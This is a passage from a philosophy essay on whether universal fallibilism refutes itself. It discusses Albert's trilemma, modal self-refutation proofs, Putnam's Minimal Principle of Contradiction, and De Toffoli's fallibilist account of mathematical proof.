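He also reversed the relativist's inference. To make a mistake is to miss the truth, so people can only be fallible if there is something for them to be wrong about. This seems right, but it doesn't show that inquiry ever gets closer to the truth. Popper tried to fill this gap by defining when one false theory is nearer the truth than another. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that, on his definition, no false theory is nearer the truth than any other. This seriously undermined his account of progress, but not his distinction between truth and certainty. Hainscho (2023) reports that people occasionally blame Popper for "post-truth" politics because he denied that anyone can verify scientific theories. They overlook that distinction, since a theory can be true even if nobody can verify it.

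Popper used the word "knowledge" in an unusual way. When he said that all our knowledge is fallible, he meant the tested conjectures of science, which need not be true. Newton's mechanics was knowledge in this sense, even though Einstein's theory contradicts it. For philosophers who hold that knowledge is factive, people only thought they knew that Newton's laws were exactly true. (John Norton's recent proposal to drop truth from the conditions for knowledge would bring the two usages closer together.)

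Popper therefore accepted that a fallible belief can be true, and that every belief is fallible, at least when it is about the world. He did not defend fallibilism about knowledge in the usual, factive sense of "knowledge". He went further than most fallibilists by denying that evidence makes a theory even probable. If a theory has survived severe tests, a scientist has reason to prefer it to its rivals, but in Popper's view she still has no justification for believing it.

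### Albert's trilemma and Bartley's policy

The German philosopher Hans Albert, who took up Popper's position, offered an argument that was meant to cover every claim, in science or outside it. Suppose someone asks for the foundation of a claim, then for the foundation of that foundation, and so on. In *Traktat über kritische Vernunft* (1968), Albert said that this can go in only three ways:

- *Regress.* The search for reasons goes back for ever, which nobody can carry out in practice.
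- *Circle.* Someone supports a claim with another claim that itself needed support from the first.
- *Arbitrary stop.* Someone breaks off the search at a particular point.

Albert called this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron in the tall story who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Mira trusts the timetable because the railway printed it, and she trusts the railway because its timetables have been right before. If she then says she simply remembers this, Albert will ask why she stops there.

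Descartes stopped at what he found evident, so he would not have accepted that his stopping place was arbitrary. Albert replied that people can doubt such premises too, and he called a claim that supposedly needs no foundation a "dogma". He compared ending a chain of reasons at something self-evident to ending a chain of causes at something that causes itself. Karl-Otto Apel quotes this comparison in *El problema de la fundamentación última filosófica* (1975), where he sets out the trilemma in order to attack it. Apel objects that, as logic, the trilemma concerns only deductive proof. Aristotle already knew that nobody can prove everything, and thought it a sign of poor education to ask for such proof. But logic alone can't settle whether the evident is a good place to stop. Apel also suspects that anyone who argues against relying on what is evident will have to rely on it somewhere in the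 argument.

This is a good objection. Albert shows that nobody can support every claim with a further claim, but it does not follow that every stopping place leaves room for error. The cogito, for example, is a stopping place that is hard to call arbitrary. The trilemma also threatens fallible reasons as well as guarantees. If a chain of reasons supports nothing unless a further reason supports the last one, then Mira has no reason at all for her belief about her train.

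Albert was prepared to accept something like this. He recommended that people stop looking for foundations and examine their claims critically instead. He thought that certainty is worthless because anyone can make a belief certain by shielding it from criticism. He described the choice of the critical method as a moral decision for which nobody can give an ultimate foundation.

Popper had said something similar in *The Open Society* in 1945. He argued that rationalism rests on an irrational faith in reason, because arguments only move people who are willing to listen to them. Bartley thought this conceded too much, since a follower of any other faith could then reply that the rationalist relies on faith too. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962) he proposed that a rationalist need not be committed to anything. She holds all her beliefs open to criticism, including the belief that she should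 do so, and does not claim to have justified any of them. Bartley called this position pancritical rationalism.

John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, complained that no criticism could defeat Bartley's position, because a good one would only confirm that the position was open to criticism. But a good criticism would also show that the position was mistaken, and Bartley would then have had to give it up. In any case, his proposal is a policy, whereas universal fallibilism is a claim about beliefs. The policy could make sense even for someone who thinks a few of her beliefs are infallible, if she isn't sure which ones.

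### "Everything could have been false"

Bartley was willing to apply his policy to itself. Critics say universal fallibilism fails when it is applied to itself. If "All claims are fallible" is infallible, it is its own counterexample. If it is fallible, it may be false, so there may be an infallible claim. Whether this argument refutes universal fallibilism depends on what "fallible" means.

In *Wenn ich mich nicht irre* (2019), Keil describes asking a university class what German speakers can call fallible. The list had twenty entries, including measurements, memories, institutions and reason itself. Keil takes the core meaning to be "not immune to error" and thinks mainstream philosophers of science have applied the word to the wrong things. His definition fits a person better than a statement, since a statement may be false but doesn't make mistakes.

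Suppose, though, that a fallible statement is one that could have been false. Universal fallibilism then becomes ∀p ◇¬p, "for every proposition p, possibly not p". Here ∀p means "for every p", ∃p "for some p", ◇ "possibly", □ "necessarily" and ¬ "not". S5 is a logic of possibility and necessity in which each possible situation is possible from the standpoint of every other, so that what is necessary never varies. The derivation below also assumes a "constant domain", meaning that the same propositions exist in every possible situation. From step 4 it adapts a proof by Damschen (2010), in *Are There Ultimately Founded Propositions?*

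| Step | Formula | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀p ◇¬p | Assumption: everything could have been false |
| 2 | ◇¬∀p ◇¬p | Universal instantiation: put the whole of step 1 for p |
| 3 | ◇∃p □p | Exchange of operators: "not every" is "some not", and "not possibly not" is "necessarily" |
| 4 | ∃p □p → □∃p □p | Theorem of the weaker logic S4 with constant domain |
| 5 | ◇∃p □p → ◇□∃p □p | Rule DR3: if "if A then B" is a theorem, so is "if possibly A, then possibly B" |
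| 6 | ◇□∃p □p | Modus ponens, from 3 and 5 |
| 7 | □∃p □p | S5 theorem: what is possibly necessary is necessary |
| 8 | ∃p □p | Axiom T: what is necessary is the case |
| 9 | ¬∀p ◇¬p | Exchange of operators, from 8 |
| 10 | ¬∀p ◇¬p, without the assumption | Reductio: step 1 led to its own denial |

If everything could have been false, then that claim could itself have been false. So in some possible situation, at least one proposition is necessary. A necessary proposition is true in every possible situation, so not everything could have been false.

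A much shorter argument reaches the same result using "Either it is raining or it isn't", which could not have been false. In *The Paradox of Infallibility*, Rönnedal (2022) argues that one should not replace p with a sentence that itself contains "for every p". To find out whether "Every proposition is true" is true, for example, one would have to check every proposition, including that one, so one would already need the answer. If Rönnedal is right, step 2 is illegitimate, but the argument using the sentence about rain is unaffected.

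Krasner proposes a more drastic restriction in *Are all generalizations false?* He holds that a synthetic generalisation, one that is not true by meaning alone, is semantically flawed if it attributes an intrinsic property to all propositions. If this restriction applies to "All propositions are fallible", that sentence can't refute itself, but only because it is semantically flawed.

Universal fallibilism is therefore false on this reading. But this reading wrongly equates fallibility with contingency, so it would count Mira's belief in her own existence as fallible and a badly taught child's correct sum as infallible.

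### "Nothing comes with a guarantee"

Fallibilists usually mean that nobody's justification for a claim rules out error. Let Gp mean "somebody has a justification that guarantees p". Universal fallibilism is then ∀p ¬Gp, and applying it to itself gives ¬G(∀p ¬Gp), which means that nobody has a guarantee that there are no guarantees. This isn't a contradiction, though it sounds odd. To refute universal fallibilism from here, one would have to infer that there *is* a guarantee of something. That doesn't follow, just as the lack of a guarantee that there is no life elsewhere in the galaxy doesn't imply that there is any.

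The derivation in S5 fails when G replaces □. "Possibly p" then means that nobody has a guarantee that p is false. The theorem behind step 7 becomes ¬G¬Gq → Gq, which means that if nobody has a guarantee that q lacks a guarantee, then q has one. Equivalently, whenever people's grounds for a claim fall short of a guarantee, somebody has a guarantee that they fall short. But people often can't tell that their grounds fall short. A student whose proof contains a subtle slip has no guarantee of her theorem, and may have no guarantee that she lacks one.

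Step 5 also fails. The rule it uses depends on the principle that all theorems of logic are necessary. The matching principle for G is that somebody has a guarantee of every theorem of logic, which a universal fallibilist will reject.

So universal fallibilism, on its usual reading, does not refute itself. Anyone who asserts it could still be wrong, as with any other claim.

### What a person presupposes by asserting it

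In Germany in the 1970s, the dispute between Albert and Apel turned to the act of asserting something. Apel and Wolfgang Kuhlmann asked what people presuppose when they take part in an argument, and called this inquiry transcendental pragmatics. Aristotle had earlier argued in a similar way. He held that nobody can prove the principle of contradiction directly, but that an opponent who says anything meaningful already relies on it, and that one who refuses to say anything is no better than a plant.

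Apel regarded a claim as ultimately grounded if anyone who disputes it contradicts themselves by doing so, and any proof of it must assume it. Kuhlmann listed radical fallibilism among the obstacles to grounding claims this way, and complained that it had come to dominate how most philosophers see themselves.

Dieter Wandschneider, who defends a Hegelian version of the project, objects to fallibilism in *Ultimate-Grounding Under the Condition of Finite Knowledge*. He argues that "truth is impossible" contradicts itself, because anyone who asserts it presents it as true. In the same way, he argues, anyone who asserts that absolute knowledge is impossible is claiming absolute knowledge.

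The first example works, but the second doesn't. When we assert something, we put it forward as true, but not as certain. Mira can tell a friend that the train leaves at 10:42 without claiming a guarantee, and a fallibilist can likewise say that no claim has one. Popper's distinction between truth and certainty is enough to answer the objection. Wandschneider also says that absolute knowledge is finite and thus fallible. If so, a universal fallibilist need not deny that absolute knowledge exists.

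Kuhlmann's side also argues that doubting something requires meaningful concepts and logic, so nobody can coherently doubt everything. This may well be true, but it shows only that certain beliefs are indubitable in Misak's sense, not that they are infallible.

Rähme, who once defended ultimate grounding and later abandoned it, offers a more careful treatment in *Performative Inkonsistenz für Fallibilisten*. Apel held that if an attempt to assert something contradicts what the speaker presupposes in asserting it, then the attempt shows infallibly that the claim is false. Rähme's first example is a speaker who says "I never assert anything". She cannot assert this successfully, but someone else could say it about her without contradiction, so her failure doesn't settle whether it is true. There are also truths of the form "*p*, and nobody ever asserts that *p*", which nobody can truly assert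 because asserting one would make it false.

The case is stronger when nobody at all could make the assertion, as with "Nobody ever claims that anything is true". Rähme shows what it would take to get from there to falsehood:

1. The attempt to assert the claim contradicts something that follows from anyone's asserting anything.
2. If so, nobody can assert the claim.
3. If the claim were true, somebody could assert it.
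4. So the claim is false.

The third premise needs its own defence in every case, since some truths can't be asserted. The first depends on a theory of what assertion is, and reasonable people disagree about that. Rähme concludes that such arguments can be good but are fallible. Wandschneider's *The Problem of 'Ultimate Grounding' in the Perspective of Hegel's Logic* makes a different objection to Apel's approach. It argues that what is immediately evident to a person in performing a speech act is evident only to her, so it can't serve as a foundation for anyone else.

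Transcendental pragmatics yields some claims that nobody could assert falsely, such as "Somebody sometimes asserts something". Like the cogito, these are narrow counterexamples to universal fallibilism, but they don't show that it contradicts itself.

Wandschneider also gave an argument resembling the derivation in S5. He restated the principle that every statement is fallible as the "contingency postulate of truth", the claim that every true statement has contingent conditions. He argued that nobody can state this postulate without contradiction, and that it implies at least one necessarily true statement. Gregor Damschen rejected the argument in *The Contingency Postulate of Truth*, using epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. According to a list at the University of Oldenburg, he spoke on the postulate at a Hegel congress in Jena in August 2002. The restatement looks like the weak point,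 because it replaces the fallibilists' claim about the grounds people have for their beliefs with a claim about the conditions on which truths depend.

Damschen nevertheless believes that there are ultimately founded propositions, and his 2010 proof was meant to establish this. He defines them as propositions that are necessarily true, synthetic and *a priori*. Suppose a relativist asserts that such propositions are impossible. A claim of impossibility is either necessarily true or necessarily false. If the relativist's claim is necessarily false, such propositions are possible. If it is necessarily true, Damschen argues, it is also synthetic and *a priori*, so it is itself an ultimately founded proposition. Such propositions are therefore possible in either case, and it follows by the rules in the table that there must be at least one.

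A relativist might deny that her claim is synthetic, and Damschen acknowledges that a defender of ultimate foundations has to show why S5 is the right logic for the purpose. If the proof succeeds, it establishes that there are truths of a certain kind, but not that anyone believes one of them on grounds that exclude error, which is what a universal fallibilist denies.

### The argument of 2009

Kvasz and Zeleňák (2009) raise a different objection in *A problem for Popper's fallibilism*. They argue that a fallibilist has to accept the proposition "'"All propositions are fallible" is fallible' is infallible", and that fallibilism therefore contradicts itself. To reconstruct an argument for this, let U be "All propositions are fallible" and let V be "U is fallible".

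- Suppose V is false. Then U is infallible, and therefore true.
- If U is true, every proposition is fallible, including U. So V is true after all.
- V therefore cannot be false, which makes it infallible.
- But according to U, V is fallible like everything else. So U is false.

This argument is better than the one in S5 because most of it still works when "fallible" means "without a guarantee". If somebody had a guarantee that there are no guarantees, there would be none, including hers. So it is logically impossible to have a guarantee of U.

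A universal fallibilist can grant all this and still deny that anyone has a guarantee of V. People believe V because they have followed a short proof, and as Hume said of demonstrations, the person who applies the rules can always make a mistake. V is infallible in the relevant sense only if following a valid proof gives a person a guarantee. But in that case simple arithmetic already refutes universal fallibilism, so the argument adds no problem beyond the one universal fallibilism already had about mathematics.

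Popper could also reply that his fallibilism, as Kvasz and Zeleňák themselves describe it, is the view that there is no certain *empirical* knowledge. V is a matter of logic, so he could accept it as certain without contradicting that view.

J. F. Post had already made a similar argument against Bartley, about openness to criticism. A pancritical rationalist holds that all her positions are open to criticism, so she must also hold the statement that pancritical rationalism is open to criticism. A successful criticism of that statement would show that nothing can count against pancritical rationalism. But pancritical rationalism implies the statement, so the criticism would also count against pancritical rationalism. So no criticism of the statement could succeed, and a pancritical rationalist seems to have at least one position that is not open to criticism.

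Bartley's defenders can answer that holding a claim open to criticism means being willing to consider objections to it, which doesn't require that a sound objection could exist. In *Ist das Fallibilismusprinzip widersprüchlich?*, Kudaka (2003) examined the paradox as Bartley presented it and two contradictions that Kuhlmann claimed to find in fallibilism, and concluded that fallibilism is not contradictory.

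### "At least one of my beliefs is false"

Many people who admit that they are fallible also believe the stronger claim that at least one of their beliefs is false. (The preface paradox concerns how it can be rational to believe this while keeping all one's other beliefs.) If Mira believes this claim and is wrong, then none of her beliefs is false. But her belief in the claim would itself be false, which is a contradiction, so it cannot simply be false.

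In practice, Mira's belief that at least one of her beliefs is false will be true, because she has thousands of others and at least one of them is almost certainly false. But if all the others are true, this belief is true if and only if it is false, much like "This sentence is false". So it doesn't quite follow that the belief must be true. It is still a candidate exception to universal fallibilism, and a strange one, because a person who holds it is admitting that she makes mistakes.

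In a paradox published in 2022, Rönnedal calls a person infallible if everything she believes is true, even if nothing guarantees that it is. The paradox concerns someone whose only belief is that she is not infallible. If she is infallible, that belief is true, so she is not infallible. If she is not infallible, she has a false belief, which can only be this one, so she is infallible. Both assumptions therefore lead to a contradiction.

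Rönnedal considers five ways out:

- *Accept the contradiction.* Some philosophers, called dialetheists, think that certain statements are both true and false. But even they need not think that this is one of them.
- *Deny that anyone can believe she is not infallible.* This follows in some standard logics of belief, but those describe perfectly rational believers. Plenty of actual people believe it about themselves.
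- *Deny that anyone can have only one belief.* Perhaps believing anything requires a whole web of beliefs. Rönnedal thinks this may be a limit of nature, but that a believer with a single belief is still logically possible.
- *Change the definition.* One could call a person infallible only if it is necessary that all her beliefs are true. That blocks the original argument, but a slightly altered example brings the contradiction back.
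- *Restrict the quantifier.* "Everything she believes" would not cover sentences that themselves contain "every proposition". This is the rule that also blocks step 2 of the derivation in S5.

He favours the last, although it requires the quantifier to range over sentences rather than the propositions they express. This restriction would also remove the exception, because "At least one of my beliefs is false" would no longer cover itself and so would be false if all Mira's ordinary beliefs were true. But it gives an odd result for the woman with a single belief. Her belief is now false, yet by the definition she still counts as infallible, because the belief falls outside the range of "everything she believes". That is a good reason to hesitate before using the restriction to defend universal fallibilism.

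In *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility*, Willard-Kyle disputes the principle that a person may believe something just because she knows she would have to be right in believing it. He calls this principle the "doctrine of infallibility", and he calls a proposition infallible for a person if she could not possibly believe it falsely. If the exception stands, the principle might seem to support the conclusion that everyone should adopt the belief, since it has a chance of being right and no chance of being simply wrong.

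Two cases support the doctrine. It explains why Descartes could accept that he exists. It also seems right about a case in which a friendly demon makes a coin land whichever way a person believes it will. The evidence favours neither heads nor tails, but it seems permissible to believe either, because whichever the person believes will be true.

Willard-Kyle's counterexample uses beliefs about one's own beliefs. He calls a belief "besmirched" if there is anything wrong with it as a belief, however slight. Suppose Mira has an excellent belief about her train and considers believing that this belief is besmirched. He argues that judging one of her own beliefs negatively makes that belief at least slightly worse, so her new belief would be true as soon as she held it. The doctrine therefore permits her to adopt it, although doing so would only spoil a good belief for no reason. Willard-Kyle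 chose a word that covers even the smallest flaw because some philosophers think that such judgments do little or no harm to the belief they are about. Others might say that the harm is to her beliefs as a whole. He answers that the example then works just as well for the whole set.

One could try to repair the doctrine by excluding beliefs that help to make themselves true, but this would exclude "I am thinking", which is among the best examples of a belief that one may hold because it cannot be false. Another repair would require that the opposite belief be guaranteed false. This would allow "I am thinking" but forbid the bet on the demon's coin. It also wouldn't allow "At least one of my beliefs is false", since a person who believes that none of her beliefs is false might be right.

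Mira does have a good reason to think that one of her beliefs is false, because she has often been wrong before. This is an ordinary, fallible reason, and it would be just as good if the belief had no special protection against being false. That protection would not help someone whose other beliefs all happened to be true, because adding this belief to them would create a paradox. Willard-Kyle points out that infallibility in his sense takes no skill or insight. Every mathematical truth is infallible for an infant, who could not believe it falsely but does not know this.

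## Logic and mathematics: can a belief that cannot be false be fallible? (1951 to 2021)

Nadia asks Owen, who gets about half his multiplications wrong, what 17 × 24 is. He says 408, and she believes him. Owen is right this time, but if he had said 398, Nadia would have believed that instead. Her belief seems clearly fallible, yet it is infallible under the usual definition.

On that definition, a belief is fallible when the believer's evidence does not entail it. But 17 × 24 is necessarily 408, so Owen could not say "408" and be wrong. Nadia's evidence therefore entails that 17 × 24 = 408, as does any other evidence, such as the fact that it rained on Tuesday. Her doppelgängers don't show that her belief is fallible either, because they all correctly believe that 17 × 24 = 408.

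The same goes for every necessary truth. If the definition is correct, nobody can fallibly believe a truth of logic or mathematics, and universal fallibilism is false by definition alone. Infallibilists should also dislike this result, because they would like to say that Nadia doesn't know the answer since her grounds don't exclude error, but by this definition Owen's word excludes it. The problem also arises outside mathematics. Many philosophers think that water could not have been anything but H₂O, although chemists needed experiments to find out what it is. If they are right, the definition implies that someone who read the formula in tea leaves would believe it infallibly.

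A contributor to *Rationalist Infallibilism*, a discussion on the PhilPapers website, proposes calling a claim fallible when its justification gives it a probability below 1. This definition doesn't solve the problem for logic, because the standard rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1 whatever the evidence.

### Fallible ways of reaching a truth

Hetherington's solution, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to call a belief fallible if the person's general way of forming it can lead to false beliefs. Nadia took Owen's word for a multiplication, and people who do that end up with a false belief about half the time. Her belief therefore counts as fallible, which is the right result. A defender of universal fallibilism could also use this amendment against the cogito.

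The definition does not specify how broadly to describe the way Nadia formed her belief. Believing Owen when he says that 17 × 24 = 408 never leads to a false belief. Using one's mind often does, but if that counted as her way of forming the belief, every belief would be fallible, including her belief that she exists. Taking Owen's word for a multiplication seems to be about the right level of generality.

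The choice matters more if Nadia does the sum herself. She multiplies 17 by 20 to get 340, multiplies 17 by 4 to get 68, and adds them to get 408. Her belief is fallible if her method is multiplication as schoolchildren do it, which sometimes produces wrong answers, but not if her method is multiplication without mistakes. Hetherington leans towards the first description. He thinks that even a sophisticated mathematician reasoning with precisely defined symbols uses a kind of reasoning that can mislead people, and adds that really proving that 2 + 2 = 4 is quite difficult. Someone who thinks that mathematicians sometimes have infallible beliefs will prefer the second description.

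In 2002 Baron Reed defined fallible knowledge without mentioning a general way of forming beliefs. As Leite summarises the definition, a person's knowledge is fallible if her belief could have failed to be knowledge, because it could have been false or for some other reason. This is too broad as it stands. Nadia could have believed the answer out of stubbornness, in which case she wouldn't have known it, but that possibility is no flaw in the grounds she actually has. *Is Fallible Knowledge Attributable?* (Coffman 2022) discusses Reed's later work and gives a narrower version, on which a belief is fallible when its justification is compatible with the belief being either false or accidentally true.

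Nadia's belief, on Owen's word, that 17 × 24 is 408 could not be false, but it is accidentally true because she ended up with 408 and not 398 by accident. Seeing this requires comparing her belief with others she might have formed in much the same way, so Reed's definition probably can't avoid Hetherington's question altogether.

When Nadia does the sum herself, whether her belief is fallible depends on what her justification is. Suppose she had made two slips, writing that 17 × 4 is 78 and then that 340 + 78 is 408. She would have reached the right answer by accident. If her justification is that she worked carefully and every step looked right to her, she could have had the same justification despite the slips, so her belief is fallible even when she makes no mistakes. If her justification is that she took correct steps, she could not have had it when she made the slips, so this case does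 not show that her belief is fallible.

Reed later argued that fallible knowledge, in his sense, conflicts with another attractive idea, that knowing something is a person's own doing, as climbing a mountain is. If Nadia's justification is compatible with her being right by accident, then whatever rules out the accident lies outside what she does and what she is aware of. In 2007 he concluded that knowledge, "as we now conceive of it, is impossible".

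Coffman thinks this argument defeats itself. He imagines someone who gets lottery numbers from a normally reliable informant, who this time is only guessing. A third party secretly makes sure the numbers come up. The winner picks the numbers intentionally but does not win intentionally, because his belief about them was true by accident. Whether people act intentionally can therefore depend on the condition that Reed places outside their performance. Since their intentional actions are still their own, their knowledge could also be their own even if it depends on that condition.

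Leite has a different complaint. He says that people who speak of fallible knowledge in mathematics have in mind a gap between a person's justification and the truth of what she knows, and that nobody has yet fully explained what it is. There is plainly a gap between Owen's word and the product of 17 and 24. But if a mathematician has followed a valid proof, the premises entail the theorem, and she can trace how line by line. The possibility that she made a mistake doesn't explain what her grounds lack if she made none.

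### Quine on revising logic

Other philosophers asked whether people could ever have good reason to give up logic or mathematics. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. O. Quine argued that no statement is immune to revision. He held that experience tests people's beliefs together, never one at a time. When a prediction fails, they must change some belief, but they can choose which. They will usually keep logic and arithmetic because so many of their other beliefs depend on them. Quine thought that logic and arithmetic differed from other beliefs only in degree, and he pointed out that people had already proposed dropping the law of excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics.

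His colleague Hilary Putnam had defended this view but came to doubt it. Putnam (1978), in *There Is at Least One A Priori Truth*, begins by noting that "unrevisable" could mean either that people would never in fact give a statement up or that it would never be rational for them to do so. Only the second is of much philosophical interest. He had defended the view that for every truth there are circumstances in which it would be rational to accept its denial.

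The best evidence for this view came from the history of geometry. Before Einstein's general theory of relativity, most scientists could not imagine an experience that would make it rational to stop believing that physical space obeys Euclid's axioms. For instance, it seemed inconceivable that space could be finite but have no boundary, until relativity made this a serious possibility. Putnam concluded that Euclid's geometry had only been "contextually" *a priori*, meaning immune to revision relative to what people knew at the time. He had inferred from such cases that no truth is absolutely immune to revision. Since he did not claim that this conclusion was itself immune, he dismissed the objection that it refutes itself as a "cheap shot".

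### Putnam's exception

Putnam then looked for a statement that would not fit the pattern. He chose the claim that not every statement is both true and false, which he called the Minimal Principle of Contradiction. This claim is so weak that hardly anyone could object to it. Even dialetheists can accept it, because they think only some statements are both true and false.

To give people reason to deny the principle that not every statement is both true and false, a future Einstein would need a new theory. Putnam points out that everybody can say in advance what that theory would be, whereas nobody could have done so with geometry. It would have to contain every statement together with its negation, including that the moon is made of green cheese and that it isn't, and that two and two are five and that they aren't.

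This theory does make predictions. It predicts that Putnam's hand has five fingers, and also that it has seven. Nobody can picture all its predictions coming true, but that isn't enough to explain what is wrong with the theory. Nobody can picture a major colour that no one has ever seen, yet Putnam could still sensibly predict that the sheet of paper in a closed box will turn out to be such a colour. He could not sensibly predict that it will be both red and not red. Putnam thinks this is because people know *a priori* that it can't be both.

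He also considers some ways of explaining the principle's status or getting round it:

- *Evasion.* Someone might say "every statement is both true and false" but refuse to apply this to any particular statement. Putnam answers that they would no longer mean by these words what people normally mean.
- *Observation.* Putnam can see that he has five fingers and that it isn't false that he has five, which is enough to show that not every statement is both true and false. But if he found out that the hand was plastic, he would withdraw the report about his fingers and still be sure that it had not been both true and false. So his confidence in the principle doesn't come from the observation.
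- *Convention.* Perhaps people make the principle true by how they use the word "false". But if every statement were both true and false, it would be both true and false that they had done this. A convention can't make the principle true unless it is true already.

Putnam never finished the paper, but he published it with two conflicting notes written in 1977. In the February note, he withdrew his conclusion. He said that one can revise a statement either by denying it or by giving up a concept it contains. Mathematical intuitionists, who use proof in place of the classical notion of truth, had in effect proposed revising the principle in the second way.

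In December he took most of this back. He argued that if the principle can be given up only along with the classical concepts of truth and falsity, then at least one conditional statement can't be given up: if people may keep those concepts, then not every statement is both true and false. Putnam added that it could never be rational to adopt a rule that lets people infer anything from anything. He left both notes in because philosophers are often torn between two views and seldom show it in print.

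### Fallible statements and fallible people

Putnam's argument is about which statements people could rationally deny. In *Fallibilism and necessity* (1979), Susan Haack argued that fallibilism is not mainly about statements. She started from Peirce's wavering over whether arithmetic is certain. *From Fallibilism to Foundherentism* (Migotti 2018) explains her diagnosis of the difficulty. If "any belief may be mistaken" means that any proposition could logically have been false, then there are no necessary truths. The derivation in S5 relies on this reading. If the phrase means that any proposition is false for all we know, then we know nothing. Fallibilists don't want to say either of these things.

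Haack avoided the problem by treating fallibilism as a thesis about people, or about "our liability to error", as she put it in *Epistemology with a Knowing Subject*, published the same year. A necessary truth cannot be false, but people can believe its negation. Nadia would have believed that 17 × 24 is not 408 if Owen had said 398. According to Haack, people can even deny propositions that must be true if anyone believes them. Patients with Cotard's syndrome, a rare psychiatric condition, sometimes insist that they do not exist.

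She used this point against Popper, who wanted a theory of knowledge "without a knowing subject", one that covered theories but not the people who believe them. If fallibilism is about people's liability to error, a fallibilist's theory of knowledge has to include those people.

Haack showed that fallibilism is compatible with necessary truth, but her thesis is weaker than universal fallibilism. The patient who denies his own existence is mistaken, but it doesn't follow that Mira might be mistaken in affirming hers. Even if people can get any question wrong, some people's answers to some questions may leave no room for error.

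Haack's thesis also doesn't distinguish Nadia's careful sum from her trust in Owen, since people can get 17 × 24 wrong either way. To distinguish them, Haack adds that some methods are more reliable than others, and that people can discover this by fallible means. Her example is the method for finding square roots that children learn at school. They may not know why it works, but they have the teacher's word for it and can square the answer to see whether it gives the original number. Nadia could similarly check Owen's answer by dividing 408 by 17.

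Putnam's example is a good counterexample to the claim that every statement is revisable, if that means that it could be rational to accept its denial. It does not refute universal fallibilism, because a belief can be revisable or fallible without being both. Suppose Nadia has a flawless proof of a theorem, and that this guarantees she is right. If her teacher and ten classmates all swear as a joke that she has made a mistake, it may still be rational for her to give the theorem up. Conversely, a man might believe the Minimal Principle of Contradiction only because a fortune-teller told him to. It would never be rational for him to accept its denial, but by Hetherington's definition and by Reed's he believes it fallibly. Warenski (2009), in *Naturalism, Fallibilism, and the A Priori*, similarly argues that people can be fallible about a claim that they believe *a priori*, even if no experience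 could count against it.

It is harder to say whether someone who understands the principle as well as Putnam does could be mistaken about it. He accepts it largely because he cannot conceive of its being false, and people once accepted Euclid's account of space for the same reason. If that is how he formed the belief, he is fallible by Hetherington's definition, because forming beliefs that way has led to false ones before. Putnam could reply that the cases differ, because here we know exactly what the rival theory would be and can see that it is hopeless. This makes the principle one of the best candidates for an infallible belief, along with "I exist". But Putnam admitted in the original paper that he had not explained how we know that no observation will ever contradict it. Aristotle and Saul Kripke had pointed out that nobody could be argued out of all the laws of logic, because all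 argument relies on them, but as Putnam said, nothing follows from this about what people might observe.

### Arguments that look like proofs

Most mathematics is unlike Putnam's principle, because mathematicians believe theorems on the strength of proofs that can run to hundreds of pages. According to a common view, a mathematician who works out a theorem for herself is justified in believing it only if she has a proof. A proof with true premises can't have a false conclusion, so on this view she can't be both justified and wrong. De Toffoli (2021) rejects this view in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, on the ground that even experts can't always tell a proof from an argument that looks like one.

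In 1910 Max Dehn published an argument for what is now called Dehn's lemma. Roughly, the lemma is that if a disc in a three-dimensional space crosses itself, but not near its edge, then some other disc has the same edge and doesn't cross itself. Other mathematicians accepted the argument and used the lemma to prove many further results. In 1929 Hellmuth Kneser discovered a serious gap in Dehn's argument, so the lemma was still unproved. Christos Papakyriakopoulos published a proof in 1957.

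The lemma was true all along and, as a truth of mathematics, could not have been false. The entailment definition therefore implies that Dehn believed it infallibly in 1910, even though he had no proof. His case is like Nadia's, except that he was a leading mathematician and other leading mathematicians checked his work.

De Toffoli describes several other cases. Alfred Kempe published an argument in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before someone found the mistake. Carl Friedrich Gauss's argument of 1799 for the fundamental theorem of algebra satisfied everyone at the time but would not pass as a proof today. Andrew Wiles announced in 1993 that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but a gap came to light within a few months, and he and Richard Taylor needed about a year to repair it.

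In all these cases the theorem turned out to be true, but a mistaken proof can also have a false conclusion. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that if infinitely many continuous functions add up to a function, that function is continuous too. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed out exceptions. On the usual reading of what Cauchy meant, his conclusion was false.

De Toffoli proposes that a mathematician's justification consists in having a "simil-proof". Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) describe simil-proofs as apparent proofs that have no obvious errors but may later turn out to be fallacious. De Toffoli sets three conditions for the argument. Other people with the right training must be able to grasp it, somebody must have checked all its parts and accepted it as a proof, and it must broadly meet the standards of the mathematicians it is meant for. To have a simil-proof, a mathematician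 must also be able to produce it when asked, answer challenges to it, and be willing to abandon any step she can't defend.

Dehn met these conditions, so he was justified in believing his lemma in 1910, and would have been even if it had been false. Nadia with her two slips would not be justified, even if she thought she had worked carefully, because anyone who looked at her page would see that 17 × 4 is not 78. De Toffoli argues again in *Mathematical Justification without Proof* (2025) that only some fallacious arguments can justify a belief.

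Reliability is not enough for this kind of justification. De Toffoli imagines a mathematician, Gianna, whose hunches are nearly always right but who can't give an argument for any of them. If one is wrong, neither she nor anyone else has a way to find the mistake. Wiles made a mistake, but he had written down an argument, so other people could see where it failed.

The more people check an argument, the less likely it is to contain a mistake, although De Toffoli warns that their checks are seldom independent. In 1998 Thomas Hales proposed a proof that nobody can pack equal spheres more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. The proof relied heavily on computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and said they were only 99 per cent sure it was valid. A leading journal published it in 2005. Mathematicians fully accepted it only in 2017, when Hales and his colleagues published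 a fully formal version.

This partly answers Leite's complaint. De Toffoli agrees that a proof entails its conclusion and so leaves no logical gap. But there is still a gap between passing checks and being a proof, because an argument can pass the checks people have given it without being a proof. Mira's evidence had the same kind of gap even after she strengthened it to include the accuracy of the timetable.

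Someone who thinks mathematicians can have infallible knowledge may object that De Toffoli gives a mathematician with a real proof no better justification than one whose argument only closely resembles a proof. Papakyriakopoulos understood why Dehn's lemma is true, whereas Dehn only seemed to, and the objector will say that this understanding guaranteed that Papakyriakopoulos was right. De Toffoli can answer that Dehn would have said the same of himself in 1910. That shows that a mathematician can't always tell whether she has such a guarantee, but it doesn't quite show that she never has one.

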